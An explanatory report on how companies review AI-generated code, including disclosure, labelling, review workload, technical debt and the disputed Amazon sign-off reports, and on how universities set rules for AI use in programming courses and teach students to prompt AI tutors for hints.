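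Open-source projects most often respond to poor AI-generated contributions, or "AI slop", by closing pull requests without much discussion and banning the people who send them. These measures suit strangers better than colleagues, whom a company has hired and would usually rather teach.

Rules do not guarantee disclosure. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that contributors disclosed AI use in only 13.9% of the pull requests that maintainers had called AI slop, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. The rate among all contributors who use AI could be much higher, because those who disclose it may also check their work, making it less likely to be called slop. A study by Chen and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), associates explicit AI policies with more disclosure. The policies may not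 be the cause, since projects that already received many AI-assisted contributions may have been more likely to write them.

### Labelling AI-assisted code

Reviewers can't reliably tell by looking whether a machine wrote the code, according to a laboratory study of 28 developers that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites. Labelling AI-assisted changes gives reviewers this information and lets a company later compare the faults in those changes with the faults in others. In a JetBrains survey that Pogorelec (2026) describes in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, teams using AI said that keeping track of which changes it had made was one of their concerns.

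The main argument against labels is that colleagues may think less of people who use AI. At a large Chinese technology company, reviewers rated engineers 9% less competent when the engineers had used AI, though reviewers who used AI themselves showed almost no such bias. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) looked for the same penalty at Microsoft. They showed 447 engineers the same four pieces of code and randomly varied whether the author had used AI and whether the author was junior or very senior.

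The AI label made no detectable difference to how reviewers rated the code or its author. The researchers did not check whether every participant had noticed the label, but 12% of the written feedback on labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 3% of the feedback on other code. Almost all participants (97.8%) used AI to generate code themselves, which probably explains the similar ratings. A company where half the staff distrust AI should expect a result closer to the Chinese finding.

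Reviewers did give identical code lower marks for quality, readability and security when they thought a junior developer had written it. The differences were small, but a company concerned about bias in review should probably remove job titles from the review screen before it addresses AI labels.

Labelling code as AI-written may do little to improve review. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Telling them whether AI or a person had written it had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In another experiment, with 28 students, knowing that an LLM had written the code led to more checking. The evidence is mixed, but the larger study suggests that effort is better spent on making changes simpler.

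*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that reviewers may stop noticing a label that nearly every change carries. When 90% of a team's code is AI-assisted, the label "AI-assisted" gives the reviewer almost no information. A more useful note would describe what the agent did alone and what a person checked, such as "The agent wrote the function and the tests. I read both and tried an empty postcode." The author of the change can write this in a minute, but would find it awkward to write without having read the code.

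### How carefully people review agents' work

Reviewers say they are stricter with pull requests from AI agents. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. About 65% had less initial trust in the AI's work, and 61% wanted more evidence before approving it. If they still had doubts, 44% would block an AI's pull request, compared with 19% for a person's. Unclear ownership of the code would make 29% pause over an AI's pull request, compared with 15% for a person's.

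*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents had no recorded review. Much of that share reflects which projects use agents. In projects that had pull requests by both agents and people, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the people's had no recorded review. Someone may also have read a change and merged it without leaving a comment.

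In the same data, people alone reviewed 8% of the agents' pull requests that got a review, compared with 25% of the reviewed pull requests by people. AI reviewed the rest, alone or alongside a person. Across all pull requests in those shared projects, reviewed or not, a person helped review about 30% in both groups. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, and many others were probably only a word of approval. A company that counts human comments as evidence of human oversight will therefore overestimate it.

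These are open-source projects. A company that requires approval before merging would have fewer gaps, but its reviewers could approve many changes without thinking about them.

The evidence on review time is mixed. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), based on 278,790 review conversations, found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no significant increase in the time pull requests took to merge after projects adopted AI. Both can be true if reviewers exchange more comments but reply sooner, or if maintainers approve easy changes faster. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that information available when a pull request was opened explained little of the time it took to merge, which suggests that merge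 time depends heavily on who is free to review and how the team works.

The volume of changes is a clearer problem than the time each one takes. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) estimates that 294 projects together received about 520 extra pull requests a week after AI adoption, or fewer than two per project. The increase varied widely between projects, and the extra work was often wasted, since maintainers merged a much smaller share of pull requests from one-time contributors. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) notes that "cheaper generation does not mean cheaper review". Companies report similar problems. Pogorelec writes that teams in the JetBrains survey found that the number of generated changes slowed reviews. InfoQ reports that engineering leaders in Atlassian's 2026 survey said they spent more time than developers managing and correcting AI output.

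### Early speed and lasting debt

The best evidence on how a code base changes after a team adopts an agent comes from *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025). The study covers 806 open-source projects that added settings for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. It matches them with 1,380 similar projects that did not, and compares how the two groups changed over time.

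In the first month, the Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from static analysis, which checks code for likely faults without running it, rose by 30% and stayed up. Code complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by about 41%, although the paper's discussion gives 25% in one place. These accumulated problems, which developers call technical debt, make later changes slower.

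According to the paper's analysis, most of the increase in warnings came from having more code, and a project that grew as fast without Cursor would have had a similar number. But code complexity was about 9% higher in projects using Cursor than in comparable projects, even after the researchers allowed for growth.

Technical debt does not fully explain why the speed gain disappeared. He and colleagues estimate that complexity would have had to triple, or warnings to rise fivefold, to cancel it. They think it more likely that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and used it less. If so, the results partly reflect this drop in use, and a company whose staff keep using the tool may keep more of the speed gain and accumulate more technical debt. Warnings and complexity rose more in projects whose Cursor users made at least 80% of the commits.

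Half of the projects had three or fewer contributors, so many probably had nobody to review code. Companies with compulsory review might do better, and models have improved greatly since early 2025. The trial *Echoes of AI* had a more reassuring result, but technical debt builds up over months. The results from He and colleagues also fit DORA's finding that AI often reduces the stability of software delivery. A team that adopts agents should track warnings and complexity from the week before it starts, because it can't reconstruct a baseline later.

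### Senior sign-off and the Amazon reports

When review seems too weak, a natural response is to require a senior engineer's approval. News coverage in March 2026 made Amazon the best-known example, but Amazon denies having such a rule.

Amazon's shopping site had several serious faults in early March, including one that kept customers from checking out for about six hours. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report, based on internal briefings and e-mails, that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's technology, planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that a document prepared for a meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the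 reference before the meeting. CNBC reported that Treadwell also wanted "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the mistake spread so far. It also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. According to *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, in the newsletter Last Week in AWS, this was Amazon's second such rebuttal in three weeks. The first, in February, responded to a report that Amazon's AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at its cloud division.

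The sign-off rule is disputed, unlike the outages, the meeting and one incident involving bad AI advice. Treadwell may have proposed the rule and Amazon may have dropped it, but no public evidence settles this. Managers therefore have no sound basis for citing Amazon as a company that requires senior sign-off, let alone as evidence that the requirement works.

Going by Amazon's account of the one incident, a second approval of AI-written code would not have stopped an engineer from acting on bad advice. Correcting the wiki might have, and a system that limited how many customers one mistake could reach might have reduced the harm.

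There is still a reasonable case for senior sign-off. Juniors may not fully understand the code they submit with an agent, as Balepur and colleagues' experiment suggests, so someone who does should review it. But this adds work for the people with the least time. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied open-source projects after GitHub Copilot appeared and found that output rose while experienced developers faced more review and rework. A rule based on the author's rank also builds in the bias that Butler and colleagues measured. It would be better to base the rule on what the change affects, and require a senior engineer's approval for anything involving payments, customer data or the database, whoever wrote it and whatever tool they used.

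### When reviewers run out of hours

Agents can increase review time by more than they increase the number of changes. Suppose a team of eight reviews 40 changes a week at 45 minutes each. That takes 30 hours, or a little under four hours per person. With agents, the team produces 60 changes a week, and each takes an hour to review because the changes are larger. Review now takes 60 hours, or seven and a half hours per person, which is roughly a working day and twice as long as before, for 50% more changes.

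If nobody decides anything, the team will probably keep spending 30 hours on review and give each change 30 minutes, so reviewers would spend less time on larger changes than they used to spend on small ones. The figures in the alternatives below are invented but plausible.

| Remedy | Reviewers' hours a week | Hours saved | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only 30 changes | 30 | 30 | The team merges fewer changes than before it had agents |
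| Limit size so that a review takes 45 minutes | 45 | 15 | Authors split large changes in two, and the saving disappears |
| Authors test and explain each change first, so a review takes 50 minutes | 50 | 10 | Authors spend about ten hours more, and an agent may write the explanation |
| Leave 20 low-risk changes to automated checks and review one in five of them | 44 | 16 | Someone classes a dangerous change as low-risk |
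| Have an AI reviewer go first, so a person needs 45 minutes | 45 | 15 | People trust it too much, and it misses what the agent missed |
| Add a 20-minute senior approval for 15 risky changes | 65 | −5 | Changes wait for a few busy people |

A size limit saves review time only if it makes authors leave out code that nobody needs. If they split each change that takes an hour to review into two that take half an hour, the team still spends 60 hours on review. The limit may still be worth having, because reviewers seem to miss more errors when code is complex.

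In this example, asking authors to explain their changes moves ten hours of work from reviewers to authors, so it saves no time overall. It can still help if reviewers are the bottleneck, and it gives authors a reason to read the code. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that agents' pull requests with better-structured descriptions got faster responses and finished sooner. This association doesn't show that the descriptions caused the difference, and a well-structured description can accompany a bad change.

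AI code reviewers are easy to buy, but developers can easily ignore their comments. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, at least 85% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started got no reply. The code's author may have fixed the problem without replying, or may not have read the comment. A company that pays for such a tool should check whether its developers read and act on the comments.

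Refusing half the changes is the only single remedy in the table that gets the team back to 30 hours, but combining remedies would let it merge more. If authors prepare their changes well enough to bring a review down to 50 minutes, the team can do 36 reviews in 30 hours. It could use four of them to spot-check the 20 low-risk changes and 32 for other changes, and merge 52 changes a week instead of 60. That would still be 12 more than before it had agents, without asking anyone to review faster. Senior approvals would take about five more hours a week, and the team would have to give up another six changes to make time for them.

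## Setting university rules for AI in programming courses

Universities leave most rules on AI use to the people who teach each course, because the same use can be acceptable in one course and not in another. An agent that writes a sorting function does a first-year student's homework for them, but it may save a final-year student an hour of routine work. As a result, students have to keep track of several sets of rules at once.

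### Who decides

Ho, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Silent on Code*, examined the public guidance on generative AI at 27 Canadian institutions, collected on 1 October 2026. Thirteen were polytechnics, which teach applied subjects with employers in mind, and 14 were research universities. In both groups, instructors decide what students may do with AI in their courses.

When an instructor has set no rule, eight of the 13 polytechnics forbid AI, compared with four of the 14 universities. Most of the others set no default. The United States has a similar mix. *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI* (Mak, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues, 2025), a report by a computing-education working group, cites a count of the top 100 US universities in which 57 left the decision to instructors. Of those 57, 27 forbade AI unless the instructor allowed it. Only one university allowed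 it by default.

A default rule matters most to students whose instructors forget to mention AI. Under a default ban, these students break the rules if they ask a chatbot about an error message, and they may not know it.

Institution-wide guidance gives programmers little help. Twelve of the 27 Canadian institutions mention code, but nearly always in a list of things AI can produce, alongside text and images. None names a coding assistant. Only the University of Saskatchewan gives substantive guidance on using AI for code, such as asking it to correct or improve a program. At least 20 institutions name some AI tool, most often Microsoft Copilot. Students could easily confuse Microsoft Copilot, a general chat tool, with GitHub Copilot and conclude that their university has approved a coding assistant it has not reviewed.

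The AI system Claude Opus 5.5 found the Canadian documents, classified their contents and helped to write the article. When it classified eight of the institutions a second time, 88% of its answers matched the first round. The system was therefore consistent, but it could have made the same mistake twice. Nearly all the changed scores went up, which suggests that it had missed things the first time, so it then read the main documents of the remaining institutions in full. The researchers reviewed the documents, but nobody classified them independently. The figures on who decides are probably close to right. The finding that no institution names a coding assistant is less certain, because one overlooked page could disprove it. The study also left out departments' own rules, although Western University's policy page refers to rules from a computer science department.

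Computing instructors tend to be stricter about AI than their institutions. *A Comparative Analysis of Institutional and Course Generative AI Policies* (Ganguly, Johri and colleagues, 2026) found that at research-intensive US universities, institutional guidance favoured AI use more than the guidance in computing courses did. *Analysis of Generative AI Policies in Computing Course Syllabi* (Ali, Collier and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the rules in 98 US syllabi restricted AI, usually within a statement on academic integrity. The two levels don't necessarily conflict, because a central office writes for every subject and year, while many computing instructors teach beginners whose exercises an LLM can solve in seconds.

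*Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (Lau, Boroojeni and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 169 computing instructors, of whom only 26% said that institutional constraints or policies had a positive effect on their ability to bring AI into their courses. The rest did not necessarily think the effect was negative, since they could also give a neutral answer. Respondents complained that policies rarely explained how to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones, or what to do about students who could not afford paid tools. The researchers recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts, so instructors with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

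Lau and colleagues also interviewed 13 instructors, 12 of whom had no prescriptive policy from their department or university. One instructor encouraged her students to use ChatGPT, but they were afraid to open it in front of her because other courses forbade it. Departments have good reason to coordinate rules, since those in one course can undermine those in another. They could sensibly divide the work as follows.

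| Level | What it should settle | Why at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | Misconduct procedure, approved tools, treatment of personal data, and the default when an instructor sets no rule | Students need the same protection in every course |
| Department | A shared way to credit AI in code, and how permissions widen from year to year | Students take several programming courses, often at the same time |
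| Instructor | How much help each task allows | Only the instructor knows what the task is meant to teach |

### Principles and penalties

Mak and colleagues analysed 21 university policies from several regions of the world. The policies ranged from those that set out principles and hopes for good use to those concerned with compliance, which refer students to regulations and penalties. Every policy had elements of both. The working group gathered the policies through its members and their contacts, so the sample shows which types exist but not how common each one is.

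The University of Trento sets out a vision of desirable uses and gives few specific instructions. The University of Utah puts more emphasis on compliance and on how it handles breaches of academic integrity. The University of Glasgow tells students that "we want to support you in learning how to use them effectively". Nanjing University's policy opens with principles and then reads like legislation.

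Companies face the same choice between principles and procedure, as with Oxide's ranked values and GitLab's lists of tools. Neither kind of policy is much use to a student with a broken program. "Use AI critically and ethically" doesn't settle whether the student may paste in the error message, and a page on plagiarism penalties mainly frightens them. An institution can reasonably keep to principles and procedure if each course supplies the missing detail.

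### How much help each task allows

Instructors should base the AI rules for a task on what it is meant to teach. *The Impact of AI on Educational Assessment* (2025) recommends splitting an assessment into parts and setting a level of AI use for each. Letting AI polish the English in a report does little harm if students have to learn to analyse a system, but it is questionable if they have to learn to write a report to academic standards. In a data structures course, students might have to write a hash table (a structure for looking up items quickly) themselves, but could let an AI assistant build the web page that displays its contents.

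*Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes how one instructor's rules for AI vary across several years of a degree. The first programming course bars AI, because students who have it write their first loops miss what the course teaches. In the data structures course, students may use GitHub Copilot on projects but not for in-class exercises or for exams, which they write on paper. Students in a later systems course may study with AI but must work the problems themselves, and the course on AI requires them to use it. Wherever the instructor allows AI, students must still write their reflections in their own voice.

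Many institutions express these permissions through the AI Assessment Scale, which has five levels. According to *Structuring Transparency* (2026), institutions around the world have adopted it, and it has been translated into more than 30 languages. Perkins, Roe and Furze revised the levels in *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited* (2024). The programming tasks in the right-hand column are invented, except the one at level 4, which is based on their example.

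| Level | What students may do | A programming task at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI | Work unaided, under supervision | Write a function on paper in class |
| 2. AI-assisted planning | Develop ideas and plans with AI | Compare two designs with a chatbot, then defend one |
| 3. AI-assisted task completion | Draft with AI, then evaluate and revise the result | Correct and extend a program that an assistant drafted |
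| 4. Full AI | Use any AI tools, and get marks for directing them well | Third-year project with coding tools that the university provides |
| 5. AI exploration | Devise new uses of AI together with the instructor | Build a new kind of testing agent |

In the original scale, level 3 allowed AI only to edit what a student had written, and the student had to attach the unedited version. Perkins and colleagues dropped this condition because nobody can reliably check whether the attached version is genuine. They also limited level 1 to supervised settings, because students who are told not to use AI at home may use it anyway.

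*The AI Assessment Scale (AIAS) in action* (Furze, Perkins and colleagues, 2024) reports on a pilot of the original scale at British University Vietnam, a private institution with about 2,500 students. The university banned AI in written work in January 2023 and introduced the scale that October. The last column in this table comes from subtracting AI-related cases from all detected cases.

| Semester starting | Submissions | AI-related misconduct cases | Share of submissions | Other misconduct cases |
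|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1,722 | 112 | 6.5% | 33 |
| April 2023 | 5,255 | 86 | 1.6% | 13 |
| July 2023 | 1,576 | 4 | 0.25% | 3 |
| October 2023 | 3,996 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| January 2024 | 4,159 | 4 | 0.1% | 20 |

Nearly all of the fall in misconduct came before the scale existed, although Furze and colleagues credit the scale with reducing misconduct. They attribute the earlier drop to students' growing awareness of penalties. At July's rate, the university would have found about ten AI-related cases in October, so the scale may have contributed a small further reduction.

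However, the new policy also changed what counted as a case, because it permitted uses that had been misconduct and let staff lower a mark for misused AI without reporting the student. The university had no comparison group that kept the old rules, and the researchers accept that crediting the scale alone is speculative. They suggest that access to AI may have reduced older forms of cheating, but other misconduct was more common in January 2024 than in April or July 2023.

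Average grades rose by 5.9% between October 2022 and October 2023, and pass rates rose by a third. These gains are weak evidence of learning because AI was now allowed on take-home work. The pilot covered many subjects, and its reported results don't separate programming from the others.

Critics mainly object that the scale's middle levels cannot be enforced. Danny Liu and Adam Bridgeman at the University of Sydney proposed dividing assessments into two lanes instead. The university supervises the first and assumes that students will use AI in the second. They see no workable middle ground, because an instructor who permits AI "only for planning" at home cannot check whether students used it for anything else. Perkins and colleagues reply that the scale is meant to help instructors and students talk about AI rather than to control its use.

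Lau and colleagues interviewed an instructor in New Zealand whose university has a two-lane policy, under which instructors cannot forbid AI in unsupervised work. The instructor supports the policy because the university could not enforce a ban, and honest students would have to compete with classmates who ignored it. But beginners still need to know which uses of AI will help them learn. Instructors at such a university can advise students on this and explain their reasons.

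### Attribution, data, licences and explanation

Ho and colleagues propose that rules for computing courses cover five elements: the level of AI help, how students credit AI in their code, which tools and data they may use, licensing and security, and students' duty to understand what they submit.

**Crediting AI in code.** Ho and colleagues suggest naming the tool in a code comment and briefly noting in each commit message how the student used it. A comment works well for one borrowed function, but when an agent has changed 30 files, a single statement for the whole change is easier to write and read. *Structuring Transparency* recommends disclosure forms designed for particular tasks, because permission levels set what students may do but do not record what they did. Perkins and colleagues cite research in which students were reluctant to declare AI use even when it was allowed, so the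 rule should state that students will not lose marks for declaring permitted help.

Ho and colleagues recommend that universities' lists of approved tools make clear whether they cover assistants built into code editors. Course rules should cover these assistants too, because a student who never opens a chatbot can still get a finished loop from an editor that offers suggestions by default. None of Lau and colleagues' interviewees had a policy that distinguished chatbots from AI embedded in editors or web searches.

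The instructor must also decide who pays for AI tools. In Lau and colleagues' survey, 78% agreed that unequal access to paid tools could widen gaps in learning and readiness for work. Perkins and colleagues suggest that universities provide the tools or set tasks that students can complete with free ones. University policies seldom address this. *Beyond Detection* (2026) examined 91 of them and found that only 16% covered operational matters such as budgets and infrastructure. In *Instructional Governance by Design*, Dickey (2026) argues that instructors can build limits into the tools they provide, such as requiring staff to approve an AI-drafted answer before students see it.

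Staff also need data rules, because students' programs are their own work. Kwantlen Polytechnic University requires students' explicit consent before anyone enters their work into an AI tool. The Southern Alberta Institute of Technology treats enrolment as agreement that staff may submit students' written work to an approved tool for feedback. Asking for explicit consent gives students a real choice but is hard to manage in a class of 400. Consent through enrolment is simple, but few students will know they have agreed.

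**Licensing and security.** Ho and colleagues would make students responsible for the security of generated code and for complying with any applicable licences. These duties matter little for a first-year exercise that nobody else will run, but a great deal when a team publishes its project or hands it to a client. Students can't easily tell whether a function resembles someone else's, so the rule should name steps they can take, such as turning on an assistant's filter for code that matches public sources and scanning the project for passwords.

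**Explaining the code.** Ho and colleagues suggest a rule that students should be ready to explain any code they submit and to let the instructor inspect its version history. This is the most useful of the five elements because instructors can apply it without knowing which tools a student used. It would also reveal the gap between code and understanding that Balepur and colleagues found.

The rule must also cover students who cannot explain their code. Such a student may have used AI, copied from a friend or been nervous, so a poor explanation doesn't prove misconduct. It is fairer to mark the understanding the student showed, and to open a misconduct case only if there is other evidence. This may also reduce the time instructors spend investigating. Instructors interviewed for *To Police or to Guide* (Gu and Santo, 2026) said that policing AI use added to their workload and damaged their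 relationships with students.

### Two sample rules

These rules are starting points, and nobody has tested them. The first is for an introductory programming course.

> In this course you learn to write, read and repair small programs yourself. You will do this without AI in a supervised test, which counts for most of your mark. Write the code for the weekly exercises yourself, and do not ask an AI tool to write, complete or correct it. Before you begin, turn off AI suggestions in your editor, as the first lab sheet shows. You may ask a chatbot to explain an idea from the lectures or a page of the Python documentation. You may also ask what an error message means after you have spent ten minutes on the error and written down what you think caused it. Use the university's chatbot, which is free, and do not give it other students' code or anyone's personal data. If you used it, add a comment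 at the top of your file, such as "Asked the university chatbot what IndexError means." You will not lose marks for help that these rules allow. Your tutor may ask you to explain or change a few lines. If you can't, you will get no marks for that exercise until you have worked through it again with the tutor, but we will not treat this alone as cheating.

The third rule is adapted from *The Conversational Exam* (2026), which describes a Python exam that let students ask AI to explain error messages, clarify documentation or explain ideas from their own notes. The ten-minute wait was not part of that exam. It is meant to give beginners the practice with errors that Shen and Tamkin's AI users missed. Teachers cannot enforce the wait, but the tutor can discuss the written guess with the student. At a university with a two-lane policy, the second rule would have to become advice.

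The second sample is for a final-year project in which a team builds software for an outside client.

> You may use AI tools, including coding agents, for any part of the code, but your team must choose the design and be able to defend it. Write the reflective part of your report in your own words. The department provides the tools on its approved list. Ask your supervisor before you use any other. We will not set work that requires you to pay for a subscription. Agree in writing with your client which of its code and data you may give to these tools. Keep passwords and customer records out of the project folder, because an agent may open any file there. In each pull request, describe what the agent did and what you checked, for example: "The agent wrote the booking form and its tests. I read both and tried to book a date in the past." A teammate must review the change before you merge it.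 List the libraries and any copied code in the project, with their licences. Run the department's security scan before each release, and fix or explain every warning. At the demonstration, an examiner will pick a part of the code that you merged and ask you to explain and change it. You will get marks for your code only if you can do so. If you hide your use of AI or claim a check that you did not make, the university's misconduct procedure applies.

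Much of this resembles a company's policy, so students who follow it will practise the reviews and record-keeping that employers expect. The sixth rule is stricter than most employers would be, because the university is marking an individual. The fourth rule is the easiest to evade, because an agent can write a convincing description of checks that nobody did. Supervisors could pick one description each fortnight and ask the student to repeat the checks in it.

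### Whether rules change what students do

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed students at Middlebury College, a small US college that leaves AI rules to departments and instructors. They analysed the answers of 634 of the 739 students who began the survey between December 2024 and February 2025. The survey asked how likely students would be to use AI under four rules. If the college allowed AI freely, 52.5% said they would be likely or extremely likely to use it, compared with 13.3% under a ban.

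These are intentions, so they don't show what students would do. Someone who plans to ignore a ban may not want to say so in a survey run by their own college. Each student also rated all four rules in the same question, which encourages them to give different answers. Contractor and Reyes cite a study that avoided the second problem by randomly assigning each student to one rule. A ban lowered intended use by about 21 percentage points among men and 37 among women. Random assignment makes the effect on students' answers more credible, but it still doesn't show how they would behave.

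Some of the people Lau and colleagues interviewed had found that students ignored bans on using AI for homework and then did badly in supervised tests.

Among Middlebury students, 40.9% said they would be likely to use AI if they had to cite it, 11.6 percentage points fewer than if the college allowed it freely. Some may see citation as a nuisance, and others may not know how to do it, since only 31.4% said they could cite AI properly. With no explicit policy, 42.2% said they would be likely to use AI, so a university that bans it by default should expect many students to take an instructor's silence as permission.

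Corbin, Dawson and Liu, in *Talk is cheap*, argue that universities rely too heavily on rules such as traffic-light labels, which tell students what they may do but leave the assessment unchanged. Their 2025 article for the technology site Stuff gives the example of telling students to use AI only for editing an essay, which works only if students understand the instruction and choose to follow it. Replacing the essay with a series of in-class writing tasks changes what students are able to do.

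Carrigan (2026) replies that rules are still useful because they give instructors and students a reason to talk about AI, let shared norms develop, and allow a university to pursue misconduct cases more precisely. Both arguments are sound, because a clear rule helps students who want to comply but can do little about someone who has already decided to cheat. An instructor who needs to be sure that a student can write a loop therefore has to watch them do it.

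Restrictive rules might also have drawbacks. Manikonda, Si and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning*, surveyed 118 students in 12 AI-related courses at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in the US in spring 2026. Students who thought their instructor discouraged AI reported somewhat fewer positive effects from it than those whose instructor allowed it with limits. They were also less likely to say the course had taught them to use AI more effectively.

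These are associations in one small group, and the survey collected opinions about learning rather than testing it. Instructors who discourage AI may teach material for which it is less useful. Students would also be expected to learn less about using a tool in courses that discourage it. The results are therefore a weak argument against a ban in a first programming course, where the aim is to learn to program, but a better reason to allow AI in later courses.

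Students can't follow a rule they don't understand. At Middlebury, 19% found the AI rules in their courses unclear, and in open comments students asked instructors to state exactly which uses they allowed. An instructor can check students' understanding in the first week by giving the class five short cases, such as accepting an editor's suggestion to complete a line, and asking which ones the rule permits. If a third of the class gets a case wrong, the instructor should rewrite that part of the rule before the first exercise is due.

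## Teaching students to use AI and providing university tools

Many course rules let students use AI to learn but not to get solutions. Students can follow such a rule only if they know how to ask for help without asking for the answer. A university can teach them this, or give them a tool that withholds the answer however they ask. Either way, instructors need time to do this well.

### Teaching students to ask for help

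In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of teaching students to write prompts that ask for explanation and guidance instead of a solution. The study took place in an introductory programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga in autumn 2025. Each prompt has six parts. This table illustrates them with invented wording for a student whose program should reverse the digits of a number.

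| Part of the prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| A role for the AI | Act as my Python tutor. |
| The learner's level | I am two months into my first programming course. |
| The context of the problem | My loop should turn 123 into 321, but it gives 32. Here is the code. |
| The difficulty | I don't understand why it stops before the last digit. |
| Limits on the answer | Don't correct the code or write a new version. |
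| A way of teaching | Give me one hint at a time and wait for my reply. |

To test the skill, the researchers described a classmate stuck on a programming problem and asked students to write a prompt that would help the classmate learn. Trained assistants marked each prompt on the six parts. In the first week of term, students averaged about 24%. Most already gave the context and the difficulty, since people asking for help normally paste in their code and describe what went wrong. They rarely gave the AI a role, stated their level or set limits on the answer.

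The researchers randomly assigned all 1,024 students in the course to one of four versions of a lesson, which was part of a compulsory lab assignment in week 8. Students took a second test right after the lesson and a third about six weeks later, as a bonus question in the final exam.

| Version | What students did | Median minutes | Gain straight away (points) | Gain six weeks later (points) | Final exam score |
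|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Read two sentences about using AI as a tutor, not a shortcut | 0.9 | 8 | 6 | 67.2% |
| Worked examples | Read three comic strips with good prompts | 3 | 39 | 15 | 70.8% |
| Selection | Built prompts for the same three cases by choosing each part from three options | 11 | 45 | 17 | 69.1% |
| Selection and writing | Also wrote each part themselves and revised it after automatic feedback | 37 | 51 | 24 | 71.0% |

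The immediate gains of 8 to 51 percentage points shrank to between 6 and 24 by the end of term. The group that practised writing kept the most, but its average was then only 47% of full marks. Some habits almost disappeared. For example, students who had read the worked examples scored 48 points higher on giving the AI a role straight after the lesson, but six weeks later they were only 5 points above their starting score.

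The later figures are better evidence of skill. Students took the first two tests at home with chatbots available, so an AI may have written some of the prompts. They took the last one on paper in the exam hall, and it was about databases, which the course had not covered.

The benefit of the two-sentence reminder is less certain than Xiao and colleagues suggest. Every group received some instruction, so the trial can't show how much students would have improved just by using chatbots for another few months. The comparisons between groups are more reliable because students were assigned to them at random. After six weeks, students given the worked examples had gained about 9 points more than those given the reminder, and students given the writing exercise had gained about 18 points more. However, the marking scheme rewarded the six parts of a prompt that the longer lessons taught. The test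 also measured only whether students could write such a prompt when asked, and they may still ask a chatbot for the answer when a deadline is close.

Only 431 of the 1,024 students (42%) completed every stage. Before the first test, 490 left because they dropped the course, did not consent to the research or did not finish the survey. They had not yet received any lessons, so the lessons can't have caused them to leave. Another 103 did not answer the bonus question in the final exam. Between 41% and 44% of each of the four groups remained, so the comparison between lessons is probably fair. But the results may not hold for struggling students, because they come only from students who stayed in the course and answered an optional question.

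### Why exam scores did not differ

The four groups' average scores on the final exam differed by less than four points, which chance could easily explain. Xiao and colleagues calculate that the data are consistent with differences of up to 7.6 points, or about 0.45 standard deviations, so they can rule out a large effect but not a small one. A short lesson would be unlikely to have a large effect anyway. In Matthew Kraft's 2020 review of trials in schools, the median effect was 0.10 standard deviations, which would be less than two points on this exam.

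A real benefit might also have failed to appear for other reasons. The trial compared four lessons with one another and had no group without a lesson. Xiao and colleagues also point out that a good prompt only starts a conversation, and students learn from what they do next. A student can ask for hints, read five of them without thinking and copy the last. The researchers did not collect the conversations. Students in every group estimated that they used AI for learning more than once a week, and those who got only the reminder reported about as much use as those who had practised for 37 minutes.

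An instructor can therefore justify such a lesson as an easy way to explain a rule, without promising better marks. The worked examples seem the most practical option, since students need three minutes to read them and the instructor needs no special software. Because the gains faded, showing the examples again later in the term may help, though the researchers did not test repetition. The full writing exercise makes more sense in a course that expects students to work with chatbots every week.

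### How a course tutor holds back solutions

Students who forget the lesson can still get guidance from a course tutor, a chatbot that the university or instructor sets up for one course. When a student asks a question, the software usually searches the lecture notes and exercises for relevant passages and sends them to an LLM along with the question. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, keeps the answer close to what the course teaches. The software also adds hidden instructions for the model, such as to ask what the student has tried, give one hint at a time and never write the whole function.

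*Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (Groher, Heißenberger and Vierhauser, 2026) describes a tutor of this kind for an introductory Python course. The tutor combines a browser-based programming environment, a search of the course materials and a chatbot that responds with hints and questions instead of complete solutions. It supported homework on collections (ways of storing several values together) and functions, two topics that students find hard. Harvard's introductory course CS50 has offered students a similar chatbot, presented as a rubber duck, since 2023.

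A student with the reversed-digits problem might ask such a tutor to fix the loop. A general chatbot would probably return a corrected program, but the tutor might ask what value the variable holds when the loop stops, then suggest working through 123 on paper. The student still has to discover that the loop ends one step too early.

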